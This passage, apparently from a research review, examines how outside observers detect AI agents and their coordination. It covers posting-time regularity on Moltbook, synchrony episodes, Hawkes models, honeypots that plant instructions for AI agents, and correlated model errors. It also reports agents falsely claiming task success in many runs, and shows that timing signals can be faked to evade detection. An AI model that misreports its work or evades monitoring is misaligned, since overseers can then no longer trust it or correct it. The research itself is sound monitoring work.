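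Small samples are another problem. Five posts give only four gaps, and four random gaps will sometimes be similar by luck. For a Poisson process, four gaps have a 20 per cent chance of a CoV below 0.5 if the standard deviation divides by the number of gaps, and a 13 per cent chance if it divides by one less, as is usual for samples. If every account had posted five times at random, Li's method would have labelled between 13 and 20 per cent of them autonomous, a range that includes the 15.3 per cent it found. A sixth post lowers the range to between 8 and 13 per cent. Many accounts posted more often than that, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole group, but a higher minimum number of posts would have made the label more reliable.

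A different statistic, r, would identify an agent that skips some of its turns. It treats each post as a mark on a clock face that takes four hours to go round instead of twelve. An agent that wakes every four hours always posts at the same point on the dial, however many turns it skips. The value of r is 1 if all the marks coincide and close to 0 if many marks are spread evenly, so this agent scores 1 on r and 0.84 on the CoV. The method needs more than a handful of posts, because five posts at random times typically give an r of about 0.4. It also fails if the timer drifts or resets whenever the agent acts.

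Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, pooled 220,461 Moltbook comments and calculated an r of 0.0308. With so many comments, even this slight clustering is statistically significant, but it is far too weak to indicate that the site as a whole followed a four-hour cycle. Individual agents could still have been on four-hour timers, because timers that started at different moments would cancel out in the pooled data. Calculating r separately for each account would be a fairer test of Li's premise.

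Agents on a schedule that researchers control could supply the known cases that Li lacked, though even their timing can be irregular. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a team's own Moltbook agents, which were supposed to run every 20 minutes for a week, or 504 sessions each, but averaged about 400. When a session hit the limits of the server or the site, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a faster or slower rate. They therefore affected when the agents ran without prompting what they wrote.

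### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Moltbook's restart on 3 February cancelled every agent's login token, and Li argues that this would affect autonomous and human-operated agents differently. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and Li concludes that the human-influenced agents returned first. Elsewhere, however, the paper reports that 47.9 per cent of authors were autonomous from 3 to 6 February, the highest share of any period. Li's explanation is that scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before their human operators did.

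The two percentages can both be right, since irregular accounts may have dominated the first six hours and regular ones the following days, but the two explanations contradict each other. If the restart cancelled every token, no agent, scheduled or not, could post until its owner logged it back in. Li makes this point in another passage, which says the owners of regular agents had to notice the outage first. Li thus treats both orders of return as support for the classification, so neither can test it. The order of return may mostly reflect how closely owners were watching the site. An attentive owner could log in within an hour and then leave the agent to its timer for a month.

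The outage may also have distorted the scores. Li's method removes very short gaps but, as described, keeps the long gap left by the outage. In the nine-day example in the table above, a single interruption gives a perfectly regular agent a score of 1.13. Accounts that were active before and after the outage would therefore look irregular over the full fourteen days, and these same accounts are the ones likely to post soon after a restart. They could look regular in a window that begins after the restart, because it excludes that gap. This would produce both of Li's percentages without any difference in human involvement.

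The comparison figures are also uncertain. The paper's headline share of irregular accounts is 54.8 per cent, but its comparison at the restart uses 36.9 per cent without explanation. With the higher figure, irregular accounts would be over-represented in the first six hours by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.4. A high autonomous share over four days is also partly due to the short observation period. Li found that extending the period from ten days to fourteen lowered the share by 4.7 percentage points, because accounts that had looked regular turned out not to be.

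The site may not have been fully offline. Whichever of Li's two starting dates is right, the shutdown should have covered the whole of 2 February. But Price and colleagues collected 7,899 posts from that day, and Eziz found an unbroken run of comments that began at 04:20 that day and lasted 63.5 hours. Li's own data include 101 comments on 2 February from the four high-volume accounts. The outage may have affected only some agents, or the website may have been down while the interface that agents use kept working. If many agents could post throughout, there was no common restart from which to measure their return.

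The study still usefully describes how Moltbook accounts spaced their posts, but it does not establish that 54.8 per cent of the accounts, or any other particular share, were under human influence.

### Hours of the day

People have to sleep, so activity around the clock is an obvious sign of a machine. Price and colleagues drew daily profiles for the 20 most active Moltbook agents that had at least 20 actions and had been active for at least a day. None spread its activity evenly over the 24 hours, though the most even came very close. The most concentrated was slightly more uneven than an agent that splits its actions equally between two hours of the day.

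Price and colleagues suggest that the concentrated profiles come from fixed running times and that the more even ones may come from interactive use or from operation in several places. This reverses the usual assumption that round-the-clock activity comes from automation and activity concentrated in a few hours comes from people. Both of their explanations are plausible, since a company might run an agent only in office hours, and staff in three time zones might prompt the same agent all day and night.

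A profile based on a short period can also mislead. An agent that makes 2,000 comments one afternoon and a few the next morning has a very uneven profile but no daily rhythm, because nothing has repeated. The test that Price and colleagues used treats every action as independent, so a single burst is enough for an agent to fail it. An observer needs several days of data to check that the busy hours recur.

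A genuine daily rhythm in an agent's activity may reflect its owner's schedule, even when nobody is prompting the agent. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a Moltbook post in which an agent describes a routine called the Nightly Build. At 3 a.m. local time, while its owner is asleep, it fixes some small annoyance in the owner's work. An agent like this would be active while its owner sleeps, and one with quiet hours would stop acting when its owner goes to bed. Either pattern would give a clue to the owner's time zone.

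### Response times

Response latency is the time between an event and an agent's reaction to it. Eziz found that only 9.6 per cent of comments on Moltbook received a direct reply, but half of the first replies arrived within 4.55 seconds and 88 per cent within 30 seconds. In a sample of Reddit discussions from the same week, 36 per cent of comments received a direct reply, and replies took much longer. The 4.55-second median mostly reflects social and casual submolts, which accounted for 85 per cent of the Moltbook comments. In technical and philosophical submolts, the median was over 100 seconds.

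These figures describe the population and may be a poor guide to any one agent's timing. If 1,000 agents each check the site every 30 minutes at unrelated times, the site is checked every 1.8 seconds on average. A new post could therefore get a comment almost immediately, even though each agent takes an average of 15 minutes to notice it. *Form Without Function* reports a median of 55 seconds to a post's first comment, which is compatible with agents running on slow timers. Measuring a single agent's latency requires knowing when it saw the post or comment it reacted to, and a public forum does not record this.

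A honeypot is a decoy computer that security researchers leave exposed so that they can study whoever attacks it. It avoids the problem because it sends the attacker each message itself and can record when it did so. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research built to find AI agents among ordinary attackers. The researchers planted instructions in the welcome message, in the output of common commands and in files. A typical instruction was for any language model reading it to run a meaningless command before continuing with its task.

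An ordinary attack script would ignore the instruction, but a curious person might follow it, so the researchers used response time to tell people from agents. In their own tests, agents running on GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, usually answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary scripts also answered within 1.7 seconds, so the researchers still needed the instruction to tell agents from scripts.

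In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and detected eight possible agents. In one session, the attacker followed the planted instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, so the researchers considered it a likely agent. In another, the attacker also followed the instruction but often took more than ten seconds between commands. The researchers thought this was probably a person, though it could have been a slow agent. An agent whose model reasons at length before each step could easily be that slow, so a response-time threshold based on 2024 models would have to be updated regularly.

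The planted instructions have become less dependable as well. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out that developers increasingly train models, and build the software around them, to resist such instructions. An agent that ignores the instructions looks like an ordinary script, however quickly it responds. Some agents can also recognise honeypots. One attack agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 19 per cent of cases, and in 97 per cent when its prompt listed the telltale signs.

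### Imitating a human pace

An operator could schedule prompts at regular intervals and get a low CoV for posts that a human had dictated. Li acknowledges this among the study's limitations, but describes the heartbeat as difficult to fake because a person would struggle to keep up four-hour intervals over dozens of posts. An operator can hide automation just as easily by having the program draw each waiting time at random from an exponential distribution, which gives a CoV of about 1, and by barring it from posting at night, which gives it a human-looking profile.

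People who investigate such activity professionally also doubt this signal. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on expert interviews to rate twelve kinds of evidence that an AI system might be operating outside human control. They rated only one, continuous activity at a non-human pace, as having low value for detection, because they considered it easy to mimic. Their concern is with systems that may be trying to escape notice. Most Moltbook agents had no reason to disguise their timing, so the signal is more useful there.

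Extreme speed is still evidence of automation, because an operator can slow software down but a person cannot type that fast. Li mentions an account called ClaudeOpenBot that posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours, with a median gap of 2.2 seconds. Software must have posted them, though an ordinary script could do so as easily as an AI agent. At a plausible human pace of one comment every two minutes for eight hours a day, the account would have needed about 35 days. An operator could instead divide the comments among 35 accounts and finish in one day, without any single account's timing standing out.

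## Agents acting at the same moment

Dividing comments among 35 accounts hides an operator's speed, but the accounts may still act at nearly the same times. Synchrony is this closeness in time between the actions of different agents. It differs from regularity, which the CoV measures within one agent's record. Suppose one agent posts at noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m., and another at 2 p.m., 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. Both are perfectly regular, but they never post together. Two agents that post at erratic times, but always within ten seconds of each other, are synchronous despite being irregular.

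Observers usually look for synchrony around a target, such as a post or a file. In a co-action episode, at least k distinct agents act on the same target within a window of length Δ. If N(c, t) is the number of distinct agents that act on target c between times t and t + Δ, an episode occurs whenever

N(c, t) ≥ k

With k = 5 and Δ = 10 minutes, five agents that comment on a post at 12:00, 12:02, 12:03, 12:07 and 12:09 produce an episode, but one agent that comments five times does not. If two more agents comment at 12:11 and 12:12, the windows overlap, and the observer merges them into one episode of seven agents lasting 12 minutes.

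*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) applies this rule to 30 days of Moltbook activity, from 28 January to 26 February. The dataset has 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. The paper describes Δ as the length of the window, but its formula accepts any action up to Δ before or after a given moment, which would make the window 2Δ long.

### From episodes to links

One shared episode is weak evidence of a connection between two agents, since both may have noticed the same post. If the same two agents appear together on a dozen unrelated posts, chance becomes a less likely explanation. An observer can link every pair of agents that took part in the same episode and add weight to the link for each further episode they share. Whether the total weight is surprising depends on how many episodes each agent joined, so it needs the same kind of overlap test as a count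 of shared services.

Large episodes need less weight because they create so many links. An episode of 100 agents links 4,950 pairs, compared with ten pairs for an episode of five. For each episode that two agents share, Mukherjee and colleagues add ln(1 + n) to their link, where n is the number of agents in the episode. They intend this to reduce the influence of large swarms, but the formula as printed gives larger episodes more weight, with each pair getting 1.8 points for an episode of five and 4.6 for an episode of 100. The weight that Price and colleagues used for submolts, 1/(n − 1), would give each pair 0.25 points for the smaller episode and 0.01 for the larger. In the MoltGraph version, the average agent has links to about 50 others and 97 per cent of the agents belong to one connected cluster, so a link does little to pick out a coordinated group.

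### Chance episodes on popular posts

The simplest null model has agents arriving at a post independently, at a steady rate. The number of actions in a window then follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the probability of at least k actions is

P(N ≥ k) = 1 − e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!)

A post that draws three actions an hour has an m of 0.5 for a ten-minute window, and five or more actions in that window have a probability of about 0.00017. At 12 actions an hour, m is 2 and the probability is about 0.053. A fourfold rise in popularity thus makes chance episodes about 300 times as common. The last column of this table treats a day as 144 separate windows, and every row assumes that each action comes from a different agent:

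| Actions per hour | Expected in ten minutes | Probability of five or more | Chance episodes a day on 100 such posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.00017 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.0037 | 53 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.053 | 760 |
| 24 | 4 | 0.37 | 5,300 |

The ambiguity in MoltGraph's formula matters because doubling the window changes the probability as much as doubling the rate does. For a post that draws three actions an hour, the probability is 0.0037 with a 20-minute window, about 21 times as high as with a 10-minute window.

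Posts do not draw attention at a steady rate either. Suppose a post gets 24 comments in its first hour and none for the rest of the day. At its daily average of one comment an hour, the probability of five or more comments in a given ten minutes would be about one in a million. At its first-hour rate, the probability is 0.37. A better null model would keep each post's rise and fall in popularity and remove only finer timing, such as agents acting seconds apart. For example, an observer could move every action by a random amount of up to half an hour, count the episodes again, and repeat this many times.

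### The episodes in MoltGraph

With k = 5 and Δ = 10 minutes, Mukherjee and colleagues found 5,479 episodes on posts, averaging 8.8 agents each. They report that episodes lasted about four minutes on average and that 98.33 per cent lasted less than 24 hours. These two figures can't both be right, because if the other 1.67 per cent lasted at least a day, they alone would raise the average to at least 24 minutes. The four-minute figure may be the median.

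The rule counts upvotes as well as comments, but the dataset can contain very few individual upvotes, because its 158,924 engagement records almost exactly equal the number of posts plus comments. The episodes must therefore consist mainly of comments. At 8.8 agents each, they account for at least 48,000, or nearly half of all comments, so the rule is probably detecting busy posts rather than coordination.

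Mukherjee and colleagues then compared posts that had episodes with posts that did not, matching them by submolt, creation time and measures such as the author's activity. In the first five days, the posts with episodes had 506 per cent more comments and upvotes. The researchers present this as an observational association and don't claim a cause. They also describe their labels as weak. A post counts as a positive example if Moltbook marked it as spam and it attracted a burst of activity, and nobody checked the labels by hand. In describing the comparison, the paper uses "coordinated" for posts with spam-guided labels in some passages and for posts with bursts in others.

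Popularity could produce the association without any coordination. Suppose half of all posts draw three actions an hour for a day and the other half draw 12, and every agent acts independently. Nearly all the popular posts would have an episode, and very few of the others would. Posts with episodes would then have nearly 300 per cent more engagement than posts without them. Matching posts by submolt and time does not prevent this, because two posts published in the same submolt within the same hour can attract very different amounts of interest.

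The burst itself may also account for much of the increase, because the paper does not mention subtracting it. The average post in the dataset has 1.8 comments. If the matched posts were similar, a 506 per cent increase would give the posts with episodes about 10.7 comments. About 8.8 of these would belong to the episode, which leaves 1.9, almost the same as for the posts without one. (This calculation ignores upvotes.)

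One check in the paper fits the popularity explanation rather well. The dataset links 2,328 agents to the X account of Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, and Mukherjee and colleagues attribute them to maintenance and testing. When they excluded activity linked to the system, the increase fell from 506 to 365 per cent. The ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion are all linked to Schlicht's account, so the exclusion may have removed many of the most popular posts.

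The difference also remained large, at 352 to 506 per cent, when k varied from 3 to 7 and Δ from 5 to 10 minutes, as either explanation would predict. Several other figures are hard to reconcile. For example, 13 episodes on comments average 4.15 agents, though the rule requires at least five. The paper also reports 243 per cent more exposure, based on which posts appeared in snapshots of the site's feed. It states that 87 per cent of coordinated posts appeared at least once, which would take about 4,800 appearances if it refers to all 5,479, but the 31 snapshots contained only 3,100. The dataset remains useful as a record of who commented where and when, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

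### Four accounts with a third of the comments

The most striking synchrony on Moltbook was among four accounts that Li attributes to one controller: EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Together they wrote 32.4 per cent of the 405,707 comments in the study's initial ten-day observation period. Of their comments with readable timestamps, 99.8 per cent were posted on 5 February. When they commented on the same post, the median gap between comments was 12 seconds, and 75.6 per cent of the gaps were under a minute.

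All four accounts favoured new posts with few upvotes, so some of their comments would probably fall close together anyway. On average, they commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. If two independent accounts each waited a random time drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 minutes, the median gap between them would be 8.3 minutes, and only 8 per cent of gaps would be under a minute. The observed gaps are far shorter, which is good evidence against this kind of independence. It is weaker evidence against two independent scripts that both react to most new posts within seconds, because a few long delays could raise their average to 12 minutes. Gaps would also be short if each account had left dozens of comments on the same post.

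The varied text of the comments is evidence against a common operator. Li scored how similar each account's comments were to one another, with higher values meaning more similar. The four accounts averaged 0.157, compared with 0.258 for a comparison group. Comments from different accounts among the four were about as similar (0.160) as comments from the same account. Li suggests that there may have been several operators or one operator who deliberately varied the prompts. Because a language model can easily produce varied text, this evidence is weak. The shared day and the short gaps make a common operator likely, but Li had no ownership records to confirm it.

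MoltGraph's rule requires at least five agents, so it would have missed these four accounts by themselves. Its data also seem to have missed them, since the busiest agent that Mukherjee and colleagues list has 2,760 posts and comments in total, while EnronEnjoyer wrote 46,074 comments.

A rule based on a shared target also misses floods of new posts. *When Agents Talk* reports that on 31 January an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute. Every post was a new target, and only one other account took part in the campaign. An observer would need to count posts per minute, or group the posts by their nearly identical text, to find this flood.

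### Shared traces on Twitter

Researchers were looking for coordinated accounts on Twitter long before Moltbook opened. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method. The investigator first guesses which behavioural traces a coordinated group would share, such as images, links or posting times. The investigator then builds a graph and its projection with these traces in place of services, drops the weaker edges, and examines the clusters that remain.

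Pacheco and colleagues divided two years of tweets, collected with keywords for 25 cryptocurrencies, into half-hour intervals. They ignored accounts with fewer than eight tweets, linked accounts that were often active in the same intervals, and kept the strongest 0.5 per cent of links. Some of the clusters appeared to be running pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up a coin so that they can sell at a higher price. Others posted spam or advertising unrelated to cryptocurrency. This cut-off would keep some links even in a population with no coordination. Fixed intervals also separate tweets at 11:59 and 12:01 but join tweets at 12:01 and 12:29, which a sliding window avoids.

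Another case study by Pacheco and colleagues resembles the case of the Moltbook agents that follow a common checklist. The researchers linked accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day around the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The app made the accounts act alike, but each account's owner could have had an honest reason to use it. The researchers note that their method finds coordination but doesn't show whether it is malicious or automated.

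Later work added more traces and stricter timing. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) used five traces, including shared links, shared retweets and similar text. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a search for propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group. The search linked accounts that retweeted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance, which few people could do repeatedly without software or a plan. That threshold would work badly on Moltbook, where half of all first replies arrive within 4.55 seconds.

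Pacheco and colleagues left null models to future work, and several members of the same group have since built one. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximate version of the degree-preserving shuffle. In data on a Cuban information operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce a value that high less than 1 per cent of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90 per cent of the time for the more active pair.

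The method combines evidence from retweets, hashtags and links to rank accounts by how suspicious they are. Silva and colleagues tested it on nine sets of accounts that Twitter had attributed to information operations, each mixed with ordinary accounts. On average, its best version ranked a random account from an operation above a random ordinary account about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The results ranged from 100 per cent for a Venezuelan operation to 34 per cent for an Iranian one. Only about half of the operations' accounts had enough activity to be ranked. The model also does not account for when accounts acted or what they were interested in, so it cannot replace a null model for synchrony.

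### Outside triggers and agents' reactions

A burst of comments may come from something outside the forum, from agents reacting to each other, or from both. A Hawkes process, also called a self-exciting process, is a model that tries to separate these. It gives the rate of actions at time t as

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μ(t) covers actions caused by outside events. The sum runs over all earlier actions, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each raises the rate by α, and the effect fades at a speed set by β. The ratio α/β is the average number of further actions that each action directly triggers.

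Suppose outside events bring three actions an hour to a post, and each action sets off 0.75 more on average. Those set off others, so each of the original three leads to 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …, or four actions in all, including itself. The post receives 12 actions an hour, as many as the popular post in the earlier table, but they come in clumps. If the reactions come within seconds, the probability of five or more actions in a given ten-minute window is about 0.12, more than twice the 0.053 under the simple null model. Agents that only answer each other in public can therefore produce many episodes without any plan.

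A version with many agents gives each ordered pair its own α for how strongly one agent's actions raise the other's rate. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (2020) uses this idea to look for groups whose members influence each other. Applying it to MoltGraph's 11,874 agents would require estimating about 141 million values of α from only 101,500 comments. *VigDet* (2021) adds that a single number for each pair describes a complicated relationship poorly.

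The separation also depends on estimating the background rate correctly. *The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data* (2026) explains that researchers often let this rate vary with time to allow for daily cycles and trends. If an observer holds it constant, an hour of outside interest will look like agents setting each other off. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) found self-excitation in 79.7 per cent of the individuals whose participation in crisis response came in bursts. During a crisis, everyone also receives new information at irregular times, so the reliability of such a result depends on how well the model accounts for outside events.

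Without such a model, it is easy to mistake activity that follows a comment for activity that the comment caused. Mukherjee and colleagues describe comments on Moltbook as triggers for other agents. For example, 99.75 per cent of the comments that an agent called apex-cognition left in the general submolt preceded further activity on the same post, with an average of 144 follow-up actions. But every comment on a post except the last precedes further activity, whether or not it caused any, and one post in their dataset has 2,489 comments. Eziz is more careful, and uses the Hawkes model to think about how quickly interest fades without claiming that Moltbook's comments follow one.

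If a site's ranking favours posts with many comments, early comments will bring in agents that never read them. Even a well-fitted model would classify this as self-excitation, although the agents reacted only to what the site showed them.

### Timers, news and feeds

Jobs that run on the hour can make unrelated agents look synchronous. If 1,000 agents each check a forum once an hour and their timers are spread evenly, about 17 arrive each minute. If 300 of them are set to run exactly on the hour, more than 300 arrive in that minute and about 12 in each of the others. A null model with a separate rate for each minute of the hour corrects for this by comparing 9:00 with 10:00 and 11:00. The very weak four-hour cycle in Moltbook's comments does not rule out hourly jobs there, because actions at 9:00, 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00 are spread evenly across the four-hour cycle and cancel out. An operator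 could hide a group of agents among those that run on the hour, but the group would still stand out if its members kept choosing the same obscure post.

A breaking news story is harder to allow for, because it happens only once. Agents that follow the same news source may all comment within minutes, with no contact between them. News should raise activity on many posts about the story and among many kinds of agent, whereas an instruction to promote one post should not affect the others. News alone is also a less likely explanation if some agents acted before the story broke, or if the same group arrives together for ten unrelated stories, always on the same side.

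The platform's feed may be the most common reason agents act at the same moment. Li found that 85.9 per cent of first contacts between agents on Moltbook were comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and concluded that agents mostly respond to whatever new posts the feed shows them. Suppose 200 agents read the same front page within ten minutes, and each comments on one of its 20 posts, chosen at random. Each post would receive ten comments on average, and about 97 per cent of the posts would pass the test for a co-action episode.

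To correct for this, an observer needs to know which agents saw each post. Ten comments on a post are unremarkable if 200 agents saw it, but notable if only those ten agents did. The platform may have those records, but outsiders usually have much less. MoltGraph's snapshots of the feed are about ten and a half hours apart, too far apart to show what was on the front page during a ten-minute burst. An outsider can instead look at posts that the feed has probably stopped showing. If five agents comment within ten minutes on a two-week-old post that had been quiet for days, they may have followed a link or an instruction, and the observer can start by searching for the link.

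## Failures that agents share

A faulty tool can stop 200 agents in the same hour, just as a front page can draw that many to the same posts. To measure correlated failure from outside, an observer needs a definition of failure that works without the agents' transcripts.

### Signs of failure at a service

A service can record error codes, retries, abandoned tasks, and actions that someone rejects or reverses. On the Lisbon trip, the hotel site might refuse three requests, the agent might leave a form half finished, or the traveller might cancel the flight ten minutes after the agent bought it. Web error codes in the 400s suggest a fault in the request, and codes in the 500s suggest a fault in the server. If the flight site goes down, every agent that calls it gets a code in the 500s, so these errors provide no information about the agents.

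An agent can run into errors and still complete its task, as when three hotels turn it away and a fourth accepts its booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats retries and fallbacks after a tool error as signs of a robust agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also counts it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and hands the task to a person. From the hotel site's side, that handoff looks like an abandoned booking.

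Retries can be hard to recognise. *Taxi* (2026) describes four agents that checked warnings about possible security flaws in code. After a tool failed, the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually altered the request and tried again, while the one running on DeepSeek R1 usually switched to another tool. They almost never repeated the identical request, so a rule that only matches identical requests would miss nearly all their retries.

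Many failures leave no sign. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks with and without added hazards, such as faults and planted instructions. Agents abandoned the task in at most 0.5 per cent of runs, but they falsely claimed success in 27 per cent of runs without added hazards and in 61 per cent of runs with several. A site that counted only abandoned tasks would record almost no failures. Cancellations and refunds reveal some of the hidden failures, but only after someone notices the mistake.

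The observer also needs to know how many tasks the agents attempted, a number Pan and colleagues call exposure. Forty failed bookings in an hour is a failure rate of 80% if the agents attempted 50, but only 0.08% if they attempted 50,000.

### Measuring excess joint failure

Agents may give the same wrong answer, such as the same false tax deadline, even weeks apart. They may also fail at the same time on different tasks. In a cascade, one agent's failure causes another's, as when an agent enters the wrong deadline in a shared calendar and a second agent relies on it. Reid and colleagues distinguish cascades from "monoculture collapse", where agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, and from conformity bias, where agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them.

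The usual measure of joint failure is the pairwise correlation, ρ. If two agents fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both fail with probability p₁₂, then

ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The numerator is the excess joint failure, which is the probability that both agents fail minus what that probability would be if they failed independently. ρ is 0 for agents that fail independently and 1 for agents that always fail together.

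Suppose 1,000 agents each fail on 2 per cent of days, so that an average of 20 fail per day. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, and a day with more than 35 failures would be very rare. Now suppose the failures of every pair have a correlation, ρ, of 0.1. When one agent fails, the chance that any other agent fails that day rises from 2 to 11.8 per cent. The correlation is small, but it applies to all 499,500 pairs, so it multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is 100.9 for 1,000 agents. The standard deviation rises to about 44, more than twice the average number of failures.

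Survey statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. They use it because people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so interviewing 1,000 neighbours yields less information than interviewing 1,000 strangers. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective number of independent agents:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the 1,000 agents, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about 10, so one day's failure rate among them is as uncertain as the rate among 10 independent agents. Adding more agents hardly reduces this uncertainty, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

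An observer can also estimate ρ from daily totals. If the standard deviation were 10 instead of 4.4, the variance would be 5.1 times what it would be if agents failed independently, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.004. One agent's failure would then raise another's chance of failing only from 2 to 2.4 per cent. Nobody would notice this in a single pair of agents, but it more than doubles the standard deviation of the total.

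Pan and colleagues found excess variation of this kind in reports of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode on public roads in California. After adjusting for mileage and each company's trend, they found that the variance of the monthly counts was about twice the value for independent events at Waymo, three times at Pony AI, and only about 1.1 times at Cruise and Zoox. The counts alone cannot show whether the excess came from faults in shared software or from months of difficult driving.

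### The beta factor

Two populations with the same ρ can have very different bad days. In both of these, 1,000 agents fail 2 per cent of the time on average and ρ is about 0.1:

| Pattern | Ordinary days | Bad days |
|---|---|---|
| A rare shock disables every agent | About 18 agents fail | All 1,000 fail, one day in 500 |
| Conditions vary from day to day | None fail | About 118 fail, one day in six |

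Two populations of agents can have the same correlation between every pair and still differ in how often many agents fail at once, so an operator might cope well with one and be ruined by the other. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives two cases with three agents that each succeed 60 per cent of the time. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but all three agents succeed together 39 per cent of the time in one and 33 per cent in the other. An observer should therefore record how many agents failed on each day as well as the average correlation.

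Reliability engineers describe the rare shock with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables all similar components at once. In the first row of the table, there would be about 10,000 failures in 500 days, 1,000 of them on the one bad day, so β is 0.1. When failures are rare and the shock disables every agent, β and ρ are nearly equal. In the second row, no single cause disables every agent, so β is 0 even though ρ is 0.1.

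The beta factor shows how much a backup reduces the risk of failure. If two agents each fail 2 per cent of the time, independently, both fail one time in 2,500. If a tenth of each agent's failures come from a shared cause (β = 0.1), both fail about one time in 430. An outage at a shared inference provider is an obvious candidate for such a cause. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the independent calculation for two redundant providers and warns that it does not hold if they share a region, a model or a data source. To estimate β, someone must assign a cause to each failure, and a rare shared cause may not occur during a few months of observation.

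### The same wrong answer

The correlation between two agents' failures, ρ, can be high even when the agents make different mistakes. A second measure, agreement when both are wrong, is the share of their joint failures in which they make the same mistake. Suppose two agents answer 100 multiple-choice questions and each gets 20 wrong. If they miss the same 20 questions but always choose different wrong options, ρ is 1 and agreement is 0. If they share only four errors, the number expected by chance, but choose the same wrong option each time, ρ is 0 and agreement is 100 per cent.

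*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used two public leaderboards, which cover models that answer questions, not agents that act. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked a wrong option at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. Agreement there was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

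Picking wrong answers at random is a crude null model, because questions often include one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest, and students working independently would fall for it too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the right one and that some questions may be harder. They leave a measure that accounts for these differences to future work.

Comparing pairs of models avoids part of the problem, because every pair faces the same questions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, the regression implies that two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on errors 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy, while sharing a developer adds only 2.2 points. Using models from several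 companies therefore protects less against shared errors than it seems to, especially if the models are all among the most accurate.

Very high agreement may also reveal a hidden connection. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which appears to be built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model called text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so on 99.87 per cent of about 3,000 such questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. One company may have used the other's model, one model may have been trained on the other's answers, or the leaderboard may have recorded one set of answers twice.

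Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both aspects of shared error in one score. They start from error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often their accuracy alone would make this happen:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of questions. If they match in this way on 84 per cent, the score is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues adapted this score into Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

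Goel and colleagues found that, among more than 100 models with public weights, more capable models had higher average CAPA scores with models of similar capability from other developers. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result for accuracy. Shared mistakes matter to any operator that has one AI system check another, because a checker that makes the same mistake will approve it. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

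### Agents that run on the same model

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how much of this carries over to agents that do business tasks. Their agents calculated orders, applied refund rules, and checked payments against limits and watchlists, and ordinary code checked the results. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to a second. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B, a fairly small model. The researchers gave the second agent one of three models and ran 6,000 tasks with each:

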